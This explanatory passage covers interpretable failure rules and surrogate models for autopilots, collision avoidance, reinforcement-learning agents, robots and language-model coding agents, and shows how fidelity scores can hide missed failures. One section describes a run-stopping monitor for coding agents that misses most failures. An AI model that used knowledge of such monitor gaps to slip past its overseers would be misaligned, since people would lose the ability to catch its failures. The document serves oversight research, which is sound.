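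The researchers also checked whether individual rules made sense. For the autopilot and the network program, they kept only rules whose conditions had led to failure in every recorded test, and removed any that followed logically from another. Of the 56 autopilot rules left, they used the aircraft's handbook to confirm that 47 describe spurious failures, which are caused by inputs that make the task impossible rather than by the software. The other nine might point to real faults, or to spurious failures that only a specialist would recognise. An engineer looking for faults in a policy should probably start with rules like those nine.

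A rule that agrees with a handbook is likely to be true, but 47 true rules can still miss many failures. The check included only rules with a perfect record, so it does not show how often the weaker rules are right. The researchers found none of the 47 rules when they used only the data from the initial phase of testing, which took half the time budget. If a set of rules does not cover some condition, the engineers may have run too few tests under that condition.

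### Failures that develop over time

A threshold on a single reading cannot describe a failure that depends on how events unfold. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem using simulations of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The data covered 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, each with 77 features recorded once a second for 50 seconds. In 863 encounters, the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which was counted as a near mid-air collision.

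An ordinary decision tree treats this record as 3,850 separate numbers. If it tests the climb rate at second 34, it would miss the same manoeuvre at second 30. Lee and colleagues instead use a temporal logic statement at each split. Temporal logic adds operators such as "at some point" and "at all times" to ordinary logic, so a split can test whether, at some point, an instruction is active and the pilot is responding. A grammar defines which statements are allowed and prevents meaningless comparisons, such as an aircraft's heading against a speed.

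The number of possible statements is enormous, so a genetic search looks for a good one at each split. It minimises

f(e) = w₁I + w₂N,

where N is the length of the statement e, I is the impurity of the two groups it creates, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between accuracy and brevity. If a share p of a group's encounters are near collisions, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a group with only one kind of outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for an even mixture.

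Lee and colleagues' formula adds the impurities of the two groups without weighting them by group size. At the start, 8.6 percent of the encounters are near collisions, so a useless split gives two groups with an impurity of 0.158 each, or 0.315 in total. A split that isolates just two near collisions reduces the total to 0.157. Such a split would have almost no benefit under TREPAN's measure, which weights each error by how many inputs it affects. Lee and colleagues' formula therefore favours splits that isolate rare failures, but it can also produce rules based on very few cases, and one of their categories contains only two encounters.

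The tree sorts the encounters into 16 categories, six of which contain the near collisions. In one of these six, which has two encounters, the aircraft stay apart until one suddenly climbs or dives towards the other about five seconds before the near collision. Pilots take about five seconds to respond, so probably no warning system could help, and real pilots rarely fly like this. In another category, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and appear to be moving safely apart, so ACAS X holds back its instruction, but the aircraft then turn towards each other again. In a third, the aircraft cross in altitude after ACAS X issues an instruction but before the pilot reacts, so following the instruction brings them closer together. The ACAS X developers used the study's results.

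These trees were 95.9 percent accurate, and ordinary trees of the same depth were 93.8 percent accurate. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a tree that never predicted a near collision would be 91.4 percent accurate. The paper reports precision and recall only as averages over both outcomes, but the figures for near collisions can be calculated from these averages, the accuracy and the number of encounters of each kind. The temporal-logic trees found about 84 percent of near collisions with a precision of about 72 percent, while the ordinary trees found about 65 percent with a precision of about 64 percent. With better features, the trees therefore found about half of the failures that the ordinary trees missed and raised fewer false alarms.

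Software agents based on language models can also fail gradually, over hundreds of steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn rules for stopping a coding agent that is unlikely to finish its task. Each rule joins yes-or-no conditions with "and", and the monitor reacts if any of the rules matches. A simple example is that the agent repeats an earlier action and the resulting tool call fails. Successful runs contain such moments too, so a single match is not enough to stop a run. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, and at every step multiplies it by

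exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)).

X is 1 if a rule matches at that step and 0 otherwise. The reference rate p₀ is a limit on how often the rules should match, on average, in a run that needs no help, and λ sets how strongly the total reacts. The monitor stops the run when the total reaches 1/α, provided that a minimum number of steps has passed. A smaller α therefore requires more evidence.

Suppose p₀ is 0.1, exp(λ) is 4 and α is 0.05. Each match then multiplies the total by about 3.1, and each step without a match multiplies it by about 0.77. Three matches in a row raise the total to about 29, above the limit of 20. One match in ten steps leaves it at about 0.3. The monitor therefore reacts to persistent trouble but not to an occasional mistake.

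In a test on programming tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, which cut the text the language model processed by about 34 percent. Of the runs it stopped, 91 percent were failures, but 82 percent of all runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been nearly as accurate. These rules reduce the processing spent on failing runs, but the monitor missed about seven in ten failures, so an overseer could not treat an unflagged run as safe.

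*RIMRULE* (2026) also learns rules from the failed runs of language-model agents, but it gives them to the agent as advice. It drafts each candidate rule from a single failure, then reduces these to a compact set. Advice can be useful without showing where the agent fails. A rule drafted from one failure may describe a condition that is just as common in successful runs, so an overseer would have to check it against successes before using it as a warning.

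### Rules are limited by the features available

Jodat and colleagues' network program divides its capacity among eight classes of traffic. Six of the seven rules they learned for it involved individual classes near limits that were already known. Under the seventh, quality becomes unacceptable when classes 5, 6 and 7 together exceed 75 percent of their combined maximum. Their expert, with more than 25 years of experience, said he could not have formulated this rule from his existing tests and knowledge. The team examined the program's source code and found that it gives these three classes priority over the others.

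The algorithm could find this rule only because the researchers gave it sums of classes as features. They knew that traffic adds up, so besides the individual classes they tried all 247 sums of two or more classes. Counting the individual classes on their own as one option, they had 248 options and kept the two whose rules were more than 80 percent accurate. With only individual classes, the algorithm would have had to approximate the limit with many small boxes, and the result would probably have been too long for anyone to recognise the pattern.

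Experts can also remove a feature that matters. The autopilot has to reach a target altitude within 500 seconds. Jodat and colleagues left out the target altitude as a feature because the system should meet the requirement for any altitude in the allowed range. But higher targets take longer to reach. If the autopilot failed only for high targets, no rule could include that condition, and the algorithm would have to link the failures to other features or leave them unexplained.

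STARLA uses the network's own Q-values instead of expert features, but engineers still have to choose how coarsely to group states. When the cart's states formed 195,073 groups, the classifier was correct on only 63 percent of episodes, presumably because few episodes had any groups in common. Its accuracy was 97 percent with 1,035 groups and 77 percent with four, because dangerous and harmless states then shared a group. The cart's agent also later visited an average of 209 groups that were not among the original 1,035, and rules fitted to the original groups cannot refer to them.

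Q-values have a more serious drawback for an overseer, because they reflect only the differences the network has learned to take into account. If the delivery robot's network has not learned that wet leaves are slippery, STARLA could put them in the same group as dry pavement. No rule about groups could then separate the two, even if the robot fell on every patch of leaves. The rules could still identify states that follow a slip, such as a sudden tilt, but by then it may be too late to prevent the fall.

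*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Its method, MIND, uses a second network to break the policy's internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researchers list concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper is about to close". They name a feature after one of these concepts only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and the name must remain at least 90 percent precise on episodes not used to choose it.

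MIND can distinguish between causes of failure that look the same to an outside observer. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision when the feature for closing is active and the feature for being near the bowl is not. Its alarm is a weighted sum of how long and how often the named features have been active. This is not a short rule, but MIND can list the concepts that contributed most to the alarm.

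In simulation, the named features were at least as useful for detecting failures as the network's full activity. For one policy, π0.5, a monitor using the named features caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 3 percent of successes, compared with 95 percent and 6 percent for a monitor using the full activity. The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. Operators stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left the monitors little to learn from, and the main results could have been due to chance.

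MIND was much worse at identifying the type of failure. For a policy called OpenVLA, it named the right type in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple mechanical procedure given the same list of active concepts did about as well as the language model that writes MIND's explanations, so the wording was not the problem. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their concepts do not cover enough phases of the task. Named features can also be misleading. On the physical robot, features for holding a lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it, and MIND often confused these attempts with ones where the robot failed to put the lid in place.

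| Features | Example of a test | Hard or impossible to express |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, used by Jodat and colleagues | The throttle stays at 0.1 or lower for the first 300 seconds | Limits on a combination of inputs, unless someone adds the combination as a feature |
| Groups of Q-values, used by Zolfagharian and colleagues | The episode never visits group 5 | The order of events, and dangers that do not affect the network's estimates |
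| Temporal logic, used by Lee and colleagues | At some point, an instruction is active and the pilot is responding | Which of two events came first, because each operator covers the whole record |
| Logged events, used by Chen and colleagues | The agent repeats an action and the tool call fails | Mistakes that match none of the conditions chosen in advance |
| Named internal features, used by Ahmed and colleagues | The gripper is about to close, but the feature for being near the bowl is inactive | Phases of the task that have no named concept |

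A missing feature can look exactly like chance in the log. If the delivery robot tips over on four out of ten trips with the same slope and load, the cause may be random gusts of wind, or wet leaves on those four trips that nobody recorded. Engineers with a simulator can investigate by repeating each trip several times, changing only the random events. If the same four trips fail every time, something about those trips causes the failures, and the engineers need to find it and add it to the features before fitting the rules again.

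## What does a fidelity score measure, and how can a high score hide missed failures?

Engineers usually summarize a set of rules with a single percentage, the share of test cases on which the rules agree with what they describe. Papers mostly call this percentage fidelity for an action surrogate and accuracy for a failure surrogate. Both are calculated the same way, and a high score on either can mislead an overseer for the same reasons.

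Fidelity always depends on the situations in the test. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it as agreement under a stated evaluation distribution, which is the mix of situations that the test cases come from. Write f(x) for the network's answer in situation x, g(x) for the surrogate's answer and μ for the evaluation distribution. Burger measures disagreement as

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

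where E is the average over situations X drawn from μ. Burger's models give probabilities, but the formula also works for yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0. The squared difference is then 1 if the two disagree and 0 if they agree, so D is the share of disagreements and fidelity is 1 − D. For a failure surrogate, f(x) is the outcome of the episode.

If engineers divide the situations into regions A₁ to A_K that do not overlap, the overall disagreement is a weighted average of the regional ones:

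D = μ(A₁)D₁ + μ(A₂)D₂ + … + μ(A_K)D_K,

where μ(A₁) is the share of situations that fall in region A₁ and D₁ is the disagreement there. Suppose 90 percent of the delivery robot's trips are on flat ground, where a rule is wrong about 1 percent of them. Another 8 percent are on moderate slopes, where it is wrong about 5 percent. The last 2 percent combine steep slopes with heavy loads, and there it is wrong about 40 percent. The overall disagreement is 0.009 + 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.021, which gives a fidelity of 97.9 percent. In a hillier town, with 60 percent of trips on flat ground and 20 percent in each of the other regions, the same rule would have a fidelity of about 90 percent.

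### A rule with 98.6 percent agreement that misses most failures

A good policy fails in only a small share of the runs in any realistic test, so failures have little weight in the average. Suppose engineers test a set of rules on 10,000 runs, 200 of which fail. The rules flag 100 runs, and 80 of those fail.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
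| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The rules match the outcome in 9,860 of 10,000 runs (80 failures and 9,780 successes), so their agreement is 98.6 percent. Their precision is 80 percent, but their recall is only 40 percent because they miss 120 of the 200 failures. Those misses lower the agreement by just 1.2 percentage points because failures make up 2 percent of the runs.

A rule that never predicts failure would agree with 98.0 percent of the outcomes. The engineers' rules agree with 98.6 percent, only 0.6 points more, and a reader who sees that score alone cannot tell how small the improvement is.

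Weather forecasters met this problem in the 1880s. NOAA's history page, *Our Stories*, reports that a forecaster named Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, 100 of which predicted a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6 percent. Forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have scored 98.2 percent. Finley's forecasts were still useful. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rescored them and found a 36 percent improvement over random chance.

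That improvement is the Heidke skill score, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, a measure more common in machine learning. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If the rules had flagged 1 percent of the runs at random, they would have flagged a failing run in 0.01 × 0.02 of all cases and left a successful run unflagged in 0.99 × 0.98. Chance agreement is therefore 97.04 percent, and κ = (0.986 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.53. The rules achieve roughly half of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a rule that never predicts failure gets 0.

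Kappa identifies an empty rule but does not show which kind of mistake a rule makes. The table compares four possible rule sets on the same 10,000 runs.

| Rules | Runs flagged | Failures among them | Agreement | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict failure | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Narrow | 100 | 80 | 98.6% | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Medium | 300 | 180 | 98.6% | 90% | 60% | 0.71 |
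| Broad | 400 | 160 | 97.2% | 80% | 40% | 0.52 |

The narrow and medium rules have the same agreement, but the narrow ones miss 120 failures and the medium ones miss 20. The narrow and broad rules have almost the same kappa, although the broad ones catch twice as many failures. The broad rules agree with the outcomes less often than the rule that never predicts failure. An engineer who selected rules by agreement would discard the broad rules first, while an overseer who mainly feared tip-overs would much prefer them to the narrow ones.

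### Precision falls when failures are rarer than in the test

Many researchers test on equal numbers of failures and successes, so that a rule that never predicts failure scores 50 percent. But precision measured on such a test applies only to a policy that fails half the time.

Precision at any other failure rate follows from three numbers. Let π be the base rate, the share of episodes that fail in use. Let r be the recall, and let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of successful episodes that the rules flag. Then

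precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π)).

As π falls, the first term in the denominator shrinks and the second grows slightly, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged episodes.

Zolfagharian and colleagues scored the STARLA rules on a balanced test of this kind. For the car in the valley, the median precision of 96.25 percent and recall of 93 percent imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6 percent. In the random tests, the car's agent failed in an average of 390 out of 2,948 episodes, or about 13 percent. At that failure rate, the formula gives a precision of about 80 percent. The rules for the pole on the cart have a lower false-alarm rate, about 1.3 percent, but their precision would be only about 44 percent for a policy that fails in 1 percent of episodes.

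| Episodes that fail | Precision, car in the valley | Precision, pole on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 96% | 99% |
| 13% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 21% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% |

These calculations are illustrative and use reported medians. The median precision and median recall may come from different trees, and the formula assumes that the rules would flag the same share of faulty episodes, and the same share of faultless ones, if faults were rarer. The low fault rates are still the relevant ones, because Zolfagharian and colleagues expect agents in real use to have far fewer faults than the agents in their two benchmarks.

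Agreement does not show this fall. The cart's rules are right about nearly 99 percent of faulty episodes and nearly 99 percent of faultless ones, so their agreement stays near 99 percent however common faults are. Kappa does fall, from 0.98 when half the episodes are faulty to about 0.61 when 1 percent are. At that 1 percent rate, a rule that never predicts a fault would agree with the outcomes slightly more often than the cart's rules do.

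A precision of 44 percent may be acceptable to many overseers. In 10,000 episodes with 100 failures, the cart's rules would flag about 223 episodes and catch 99 of the failures. An operator who took over in every flagged episode would intervene unnecessarily about 124 times and miss one failure. But the published 99 percent would be a poor basis for planning the operators' workload.

Very rare failures also make good rules harder to learn. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a network to predict where an agent will fail, and reports that it is hard to achieve both high precision and high recall, especially when successes outnumber failures by more than a million to one.

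### Regions where the disagreements collect

A fidelity score corrected for the base rate is still an average within each class of outcome. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that average can conceal. It uses a scorecard for each category to describe an image classifier's decisions. A picture earns points towards "school bus", for example, if enough of it looks like wheels, window rows or yellow panels, and the card accepts the picture if the total reaches a set number. Balanced fidelity, the average of the cards' agreement rates on pictures the classifier accepts and on pictures it rejects, was 98.4 percent for twenty randomly chosen categories.

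Most of the rejected pictures were easy because they showed something unrelated, so Tredowicz and colleagues also tested each card on the five categories that the classifier treats as most similar to the card's category. The cards rejected only 62 percent of the pictures from these categories that the classifier had rejected. The beagle card rejected 16 percent, so it accepted most of the basset hounds, foxhounds and other lookalikes that the classifier had correctly told apart from beagles.

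A failure rule can have the same weakness. Most of the delivery robot's successful trips are on flat ground with light loads, and almost any rule about slope and weight will separate them from tip-overs. An overseer learns more from how the rule classifies trips where the robot barely stayed upright and tip-overs that began like ordinary trips. If the test contains few of either, the score mostly reflects the easy cases.

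Burger measured how disagreement between a network and its local surrogates varies with distance from the input being explained. A local surrogate is a simple model that describes the network's behaviour around one input. The network sorted points on a plane into two interlocking crescents. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random points around each, and tested each surrogate on 4,500 new points.

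| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 and above | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

Disagreement near the explained points was about twice the overall figure. The overall figure was lower because the surrogate did better far from those points, and more than three-quarters of the test points were there.

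Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant forecast, r, which gives the network's average probability everywhere. The resulting skill score is

1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

Skill is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant prediction. The average skill was 0.742 over all distances and 0.258 close to the explained points. By the same formula, the narrow rules for the delivery robot have a skill of 1 − 0.014/0.020 = 0.30 compared with never predicting failure.

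Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where a simple surrogate is most likely to fit poorly, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. But the edge of a failure region is also a decision boundary, and an overseer often has to decide about trips near it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with LIME, a popular method for building local surrogates. A LIME explanation can be faithful on average and wrong in exactly the cases that its selected features pick out. Allowing it more features does not fix this and may make it worse.

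A test can even include situations that cannot occur. In a second experiment, Burger generated inputs by adding random noise from a bell curve to census records, as some explanation methods do. About 73 percent of the generated records were physically impossible, mostly because they contained a negative capital gain or loss. Many people have zero for both, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help. Drawing real records close to the one being explained produced no impossible cases. Scoring a surrogate on the noisy records would measure its fidelity mostly on impossible records.

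### Fidelity gaps between groups

Some regions correspond to groups of people, and a low score in one of them can be unfair as well as unsafe. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured these differences for surrogates of classifiers in finance, intensive care, law school admissions data and criminal justice. One of their measures is the largest shortfall of any group from the average:

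Δ = maxⱼ (F − Fⱼ),

where F is the overall fidelity and Fⱼ is the fidelity for group j.

The largest gaps appeared for a network that predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam. LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its average. The gap was 11.5 points for a small decision tree that described the whole network and 13.5 points for a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Many other gaps were below 2 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so engineers cannot identify it from group sizes alone.

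The choice of score also matters. Balagopalan and colleagues tested a tree that described a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. The tree's agreement with the model differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen predicted death above a randomly chosen predicted survival, differed by 8.1 points. Agreement probably hid most of the gap because the model predicted survival for most patients of both sexes.

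Balancing the groups in the tree's training data did not consistently reduce the gaps, and in one case it made the gap much larger. Simpler explanations tended to have larger gaps. This was true of LIME explanations with fewer features and sometimes of small trees.

Later studies have looked for causes and other kinds of disparity. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) varied a group's share of the training sample, two kinds of shift in the data, and the omission of relevant variables. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared explanations for sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "he", and checked whether one group's explanations were more complicated or easier to disturb. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), notes that explanations can be worse for one group because of the model's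 bias or the explanation method's assumptions.

These studies concern classifiers, but the same issue arises for machines that work among people. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes blocks wheelchair users at kerbs. If it passes a wheelchair user on one trip in 200, a set of rules could miss all of these failures and its overall agreement would barely change. The engineers would notice only if they recorded these encounters and calculated recall for them separately.

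### Requiring several kinds of agreement

Some researchers refuse to call a surrogate faithful on the strength of one score. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large networks for tabular data. These networks read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Biloš and colleagues accept a rule as faithful if it passes four tests:

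- The rule's probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or higher.
- Its accuracy on the real labels is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- Its predictions agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data.
- It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network named in the rule.

For the network TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives in the network's ninth layer. This rule passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets, and a different rule for a second network passed on 43. For a third network, Mitra, the voting rule's correlation of 0.89 was high enough to pass the correlation test, but the rule was 4.5 points less accurate than the network, so Biloš and colleagues did not count it as fully faithful.

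The average correlation for TabPFNv2 was also 0.89, but it ranged from 0.93 on datasets with two categories to 0.80 on those with ten. The overall average therefore hides the rule's failure to meet the study's own threshold on the harder problems.

The delivery robot's narrow rules would fail the kappa test because they score 0.53, below the required 0.8. But even rules that pass could miss many failures. With 200 failures in 10,000 runs, rules that never raised a false alarm could reach 0.8 and still miss about a third of the failures. An overseer who needs high recall therefore has to set a separate threshold for it.

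The intervention test addresses whether two models reach their answers in the same way, which agreement cannot show. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call this internal fidelity and distinguish it from external fidelity, which is whether the models give the same answers. One common check of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and compares the rankings.

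Two surrogates can fit a network equally well and give different reasons for its predictions, as Burger's third experiment illustrates. Burger explained 250 predictions about census records and varied how the software generated the data for fitting each surrogate. Shuffling feature values among neighbouring records changed the surrogates' coefficients, which express how strongly each feature counts. In 16 to 20 percent of cases, a different feature became the most important. Yet the surrogates' average disagreement with the network on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

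A failure rule's good score therefore does not confirm that the conditions it names cause the failures. If heavy parcels always travel in the afternoon, a rule about load and a rule about time of day could have the same recall and precision. The engineers can tell them apart by sending heavy parcels in the morning. If the load causes the failures, banning afternoon trips would not prevent them, because the dispatcher would send the heavy parcels earlier.

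### Size, fidelity and coverage

Adding rules can raise fidelity, but it makes the description longer. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the compromise as a single problem, which is to choose the surrogate g that minimises

L(g; U) + λS(g).

L is the surrogate's error on U, the set of cases where people will use it. S is the surrogate's size, such as its depth or number of rules, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Engineers have to decide which cases belong in U before they can use the formula.

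The scorecards of Tredowicz and colleagues show that simplifying a model can barely change its overall fidelity but make it much worse at telling similar cases apart. Their method first fits a flexible model and then condenses it into a scorecard. For beagles, this lowered balanced fidelity only from 99.2 to 98.6 percent. But of the similar-looking dogs that the classifier rejects, the flexible model rejected 34 percent and the scorecard only 16 percent.

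A larger set of rules is not always more faithful, however. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from networks that classify linked items. On the Cora dataset, one method reached a fidelity of 90.7 percent with 77 rules, and the other reached 78.6 percent with 318. Both used trees of the same maximum depth but built their rules from different conditions. Engineers whose rules are too long or too inaccurate may therefore gain more from better features than from a bigger tree.

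Whoever builds a surrogate can also narrow the region it has to describe. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) use "coverage" to mean the extent of that region. Reducing coverage usually allows a simpler surrogate, a more faithful one, or both, because a straight line fits a short stretch of a curved boundary much better than the whole curve. In one of their examples, widening the region reversed the sign of a coefficient, so a feature that counted against a category in the smaller region counted towards it in the larger one. They also note that an accurate surrogate for a tiny region would be of little use.

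Individual rules involve a similar trade-off. *ReasonX* (2026) tested Anchors, a method that looks for a rule around one prediction and lets the user set how reliable the rule must be. Stricter requirements led to longer rules that covered fewer cases. For ReasonX's own method, coverage appeared to rise under stricter requirements, but probably because it returned rules for fewer inputs. An average taken only over inputs that received a rule can improve while the method becomes less useful.

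A rule that describes failures may be exactly right to flag few trips if the robot seldom fails, and one that flags half of all trips is probably too broad to help. The coverage that matters most to an overseer is recall, the share of failures that fall under some rule. Engineers who raise precision by requiring every rule to be nearly perfect will often lower recall, because they discard the rules that cover the less regular failures.

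### Scores to publish with a failure rule

Engineers help readers most by publishing the four counts and how they chose the test episodes. From 80, 20, 120 and 9,780, a reader can calculate the agreement, recall, precision and kappa, compare the rules with one that never predicts failure, and estimate the precision at a different failure rate. A reader who has only the 98.6 percent agreement can't do the rest. If the engineers balanced the test or searched for failures, they should also give the failure rate in ordinary use and the precision at that rate.

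Overseers who rely on the absence of a warning need to know how often unflagged episodes fail. Under the narrow rules, 120 out of 9,900 do, or 1.2 percent, compared with 2 percent of all episodes. If the company let the robot make only unflagged trips, more than half of its present failures would remain. The medium rules would lower the rate to 20 out of 9,700, or about 0.2 percent, but would also stop the robot from making 120 successful trips.

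The engineers should break recall and precision down by the conditions that matter to the decision, such as slope, weather, time of day and the people nearby, and report how many failures each figure is based on. A score for each rule or decision-tree leaf would also help if enough episodes reach it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends stating which region a surrogate covers and marking where it is unreliable. For the delivery robot, the engineers could note that the rules apply to dry pavements and that their recall on wet leaves is unknown.

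## If a surrogate copies the policy's actions, does it show where the policy fails?

Suppose a small decision tree chooses the same action as the delivery robot's network 99 percent of the time. Engineers need more than this agreement to find the network's failures from the tree. They could let the tree drive a simulated robot and note where it tips over, but this works only if the tree's episodes end the way the network's would. They could also read the tree's rules and judge which ones look dangerous, but this works only if the rules are right in the few states that decide whether an episode fails.

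### How small disagreements add up

An episode of 200 steps gives the tree 200 chances to disagree with the network. If the two agree with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of an episode without any disagreement is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134.

The average episode would contain two disagreements, and only about 13 percent of episodes would contain none. At 99.9 percent agreement, 82 percent would contain none. Real disagreements probably cluster, because a state that the tree gets wrong often leads to a similar one. With clustering, more episodes have no disagreements, but the others have several in a row.

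After the first disagreement, the tree may face states that the network would never have reached. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) quotes a result by Ross and Bagnell on how much this can cost. If an imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε at each state, and each step can earn at most one point, its loss over H steps is at most of the order of

min{H, εH²}.

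H is squared because, in the worst case, the imitator never recovers from a mistake. It then loses all the remaining reward, which is half an episode's worth on average, and the mistake can happen at any of H steps. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and an episode has 200 steps, the expected loss by this reasoning is about two points. If one action in 100 is wrong, εH² is 400, which is more than the total reward available in an episode, so the formula guarantees nothing.

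Steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, so a surrogate hardly ever matches them exactly, and engineers measure its average error instead. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study imitators that learn only from recorded runs. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation can exceed its error on the recorded data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. This theorem does not cover decision trees, which are not smooth because their output jumps at thresholds. A second theorem covers every kind of imitator, including trees, when the system may be unstable, as a top-heavy robot is. They also show that sufficiently varied recordings prevent the problem in some systems. Neither theorem applies to DAGGER,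 because it keeps querying the network.

### Harmless and decisive disagreements

These results describe the worst case, but many single actions hardly matter. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) ran policies many times while replacing some of their decisions with a default, repeating the previous action. They ranked states by how strongly keeping the policy's decision there correlated with success, then let the policy decide only in the top-ranked states. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the policy had to decide on only 22 percent of steps to earn 90 percent of its usual reward. It had to decide on 42 percent of steps in Pong and more than 90 percent in several other video games.

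A few moments can also account for many of the losses. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent can expect to lose if its next n actions are random. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the 5 percent of moments with the smallest margins contained 47 percent of the agent's losses. A surrogate that chooses the same action as the agent 95 percent of the time could disagree with it at all of those moments.

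VIPER's weights address this problem, but even agreement in the important states may not be enough. In an early experiment on the cart, Pouget and colleagues found that a good policy and a poor one chose the same action in 80 percent of the tenth of states ranked most important. The two policies differed mostly in lower-ranked states.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut the branches that a tree-controlled agent used least, and found that some of these branches were crucial for reward. Their method therefore runs the tree again after each round of cuts and undoes the cuts that reduced reward too much. Before pruning, they also compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks the trees imitated.

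| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Engineers who watched the tree land the spacecraft would probably underestimate how often the network fails, because the tree performs better, and they would probably overestimate it for the two-legged robot. A tree can also fail in ways the network doesn't. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that can apply only a few levels of force, so it rocks the pole around the upright position, while the network holds it still. A delivery robot that swung between two steering angles on a slope might tip over where one that steered smoothly would not.

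### Two equally faithful surrogates of a walking robot

Two surrogates can copy a policy equally well but differ in how useful they are for finding faults. The most direct evidence comes from *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026), which fitted two surrogates to a network that controls the legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. On runs with healthy sensors, the surrogates had R² scores of 0.9766 and 0.9764, where R² is the share of the variation in the network's commands that a surrogate reproduces. The researchers then introduced 37 sensor faults, such as constant offsets, stuck readings and dropouts, and used each surrogate to work out which sensor was faulty. They identified 27 of the faults with the first surrogate and 5 with the second.

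The first surrogate splits each command into a regular gait, which repeats with every stride, and a correction. Each of 57 inputs adds a share to the correction, and the size of that share depends on the point in the stride. The software learns the usual corrections and shares at 20 points in the stride from healthy runs. In a faulty run, it flags corrections more than two standard deviations from the usual value and attributes the fault to the sensor whose shares push them furthest in the abnormal direction. When the angle sensor in the rear left thigh was off by 0.3 radians, that sensor accounted for 49 percent of the abnormal correction.

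The second surrogate uses the same gait and training data but predicts the correction with boosted trees, many small decision trees whose outputs are added together. TreeSHAP, a standard method, divides each prediction among the inputs, and the software then identifies a sensor as responsible in much the same way.

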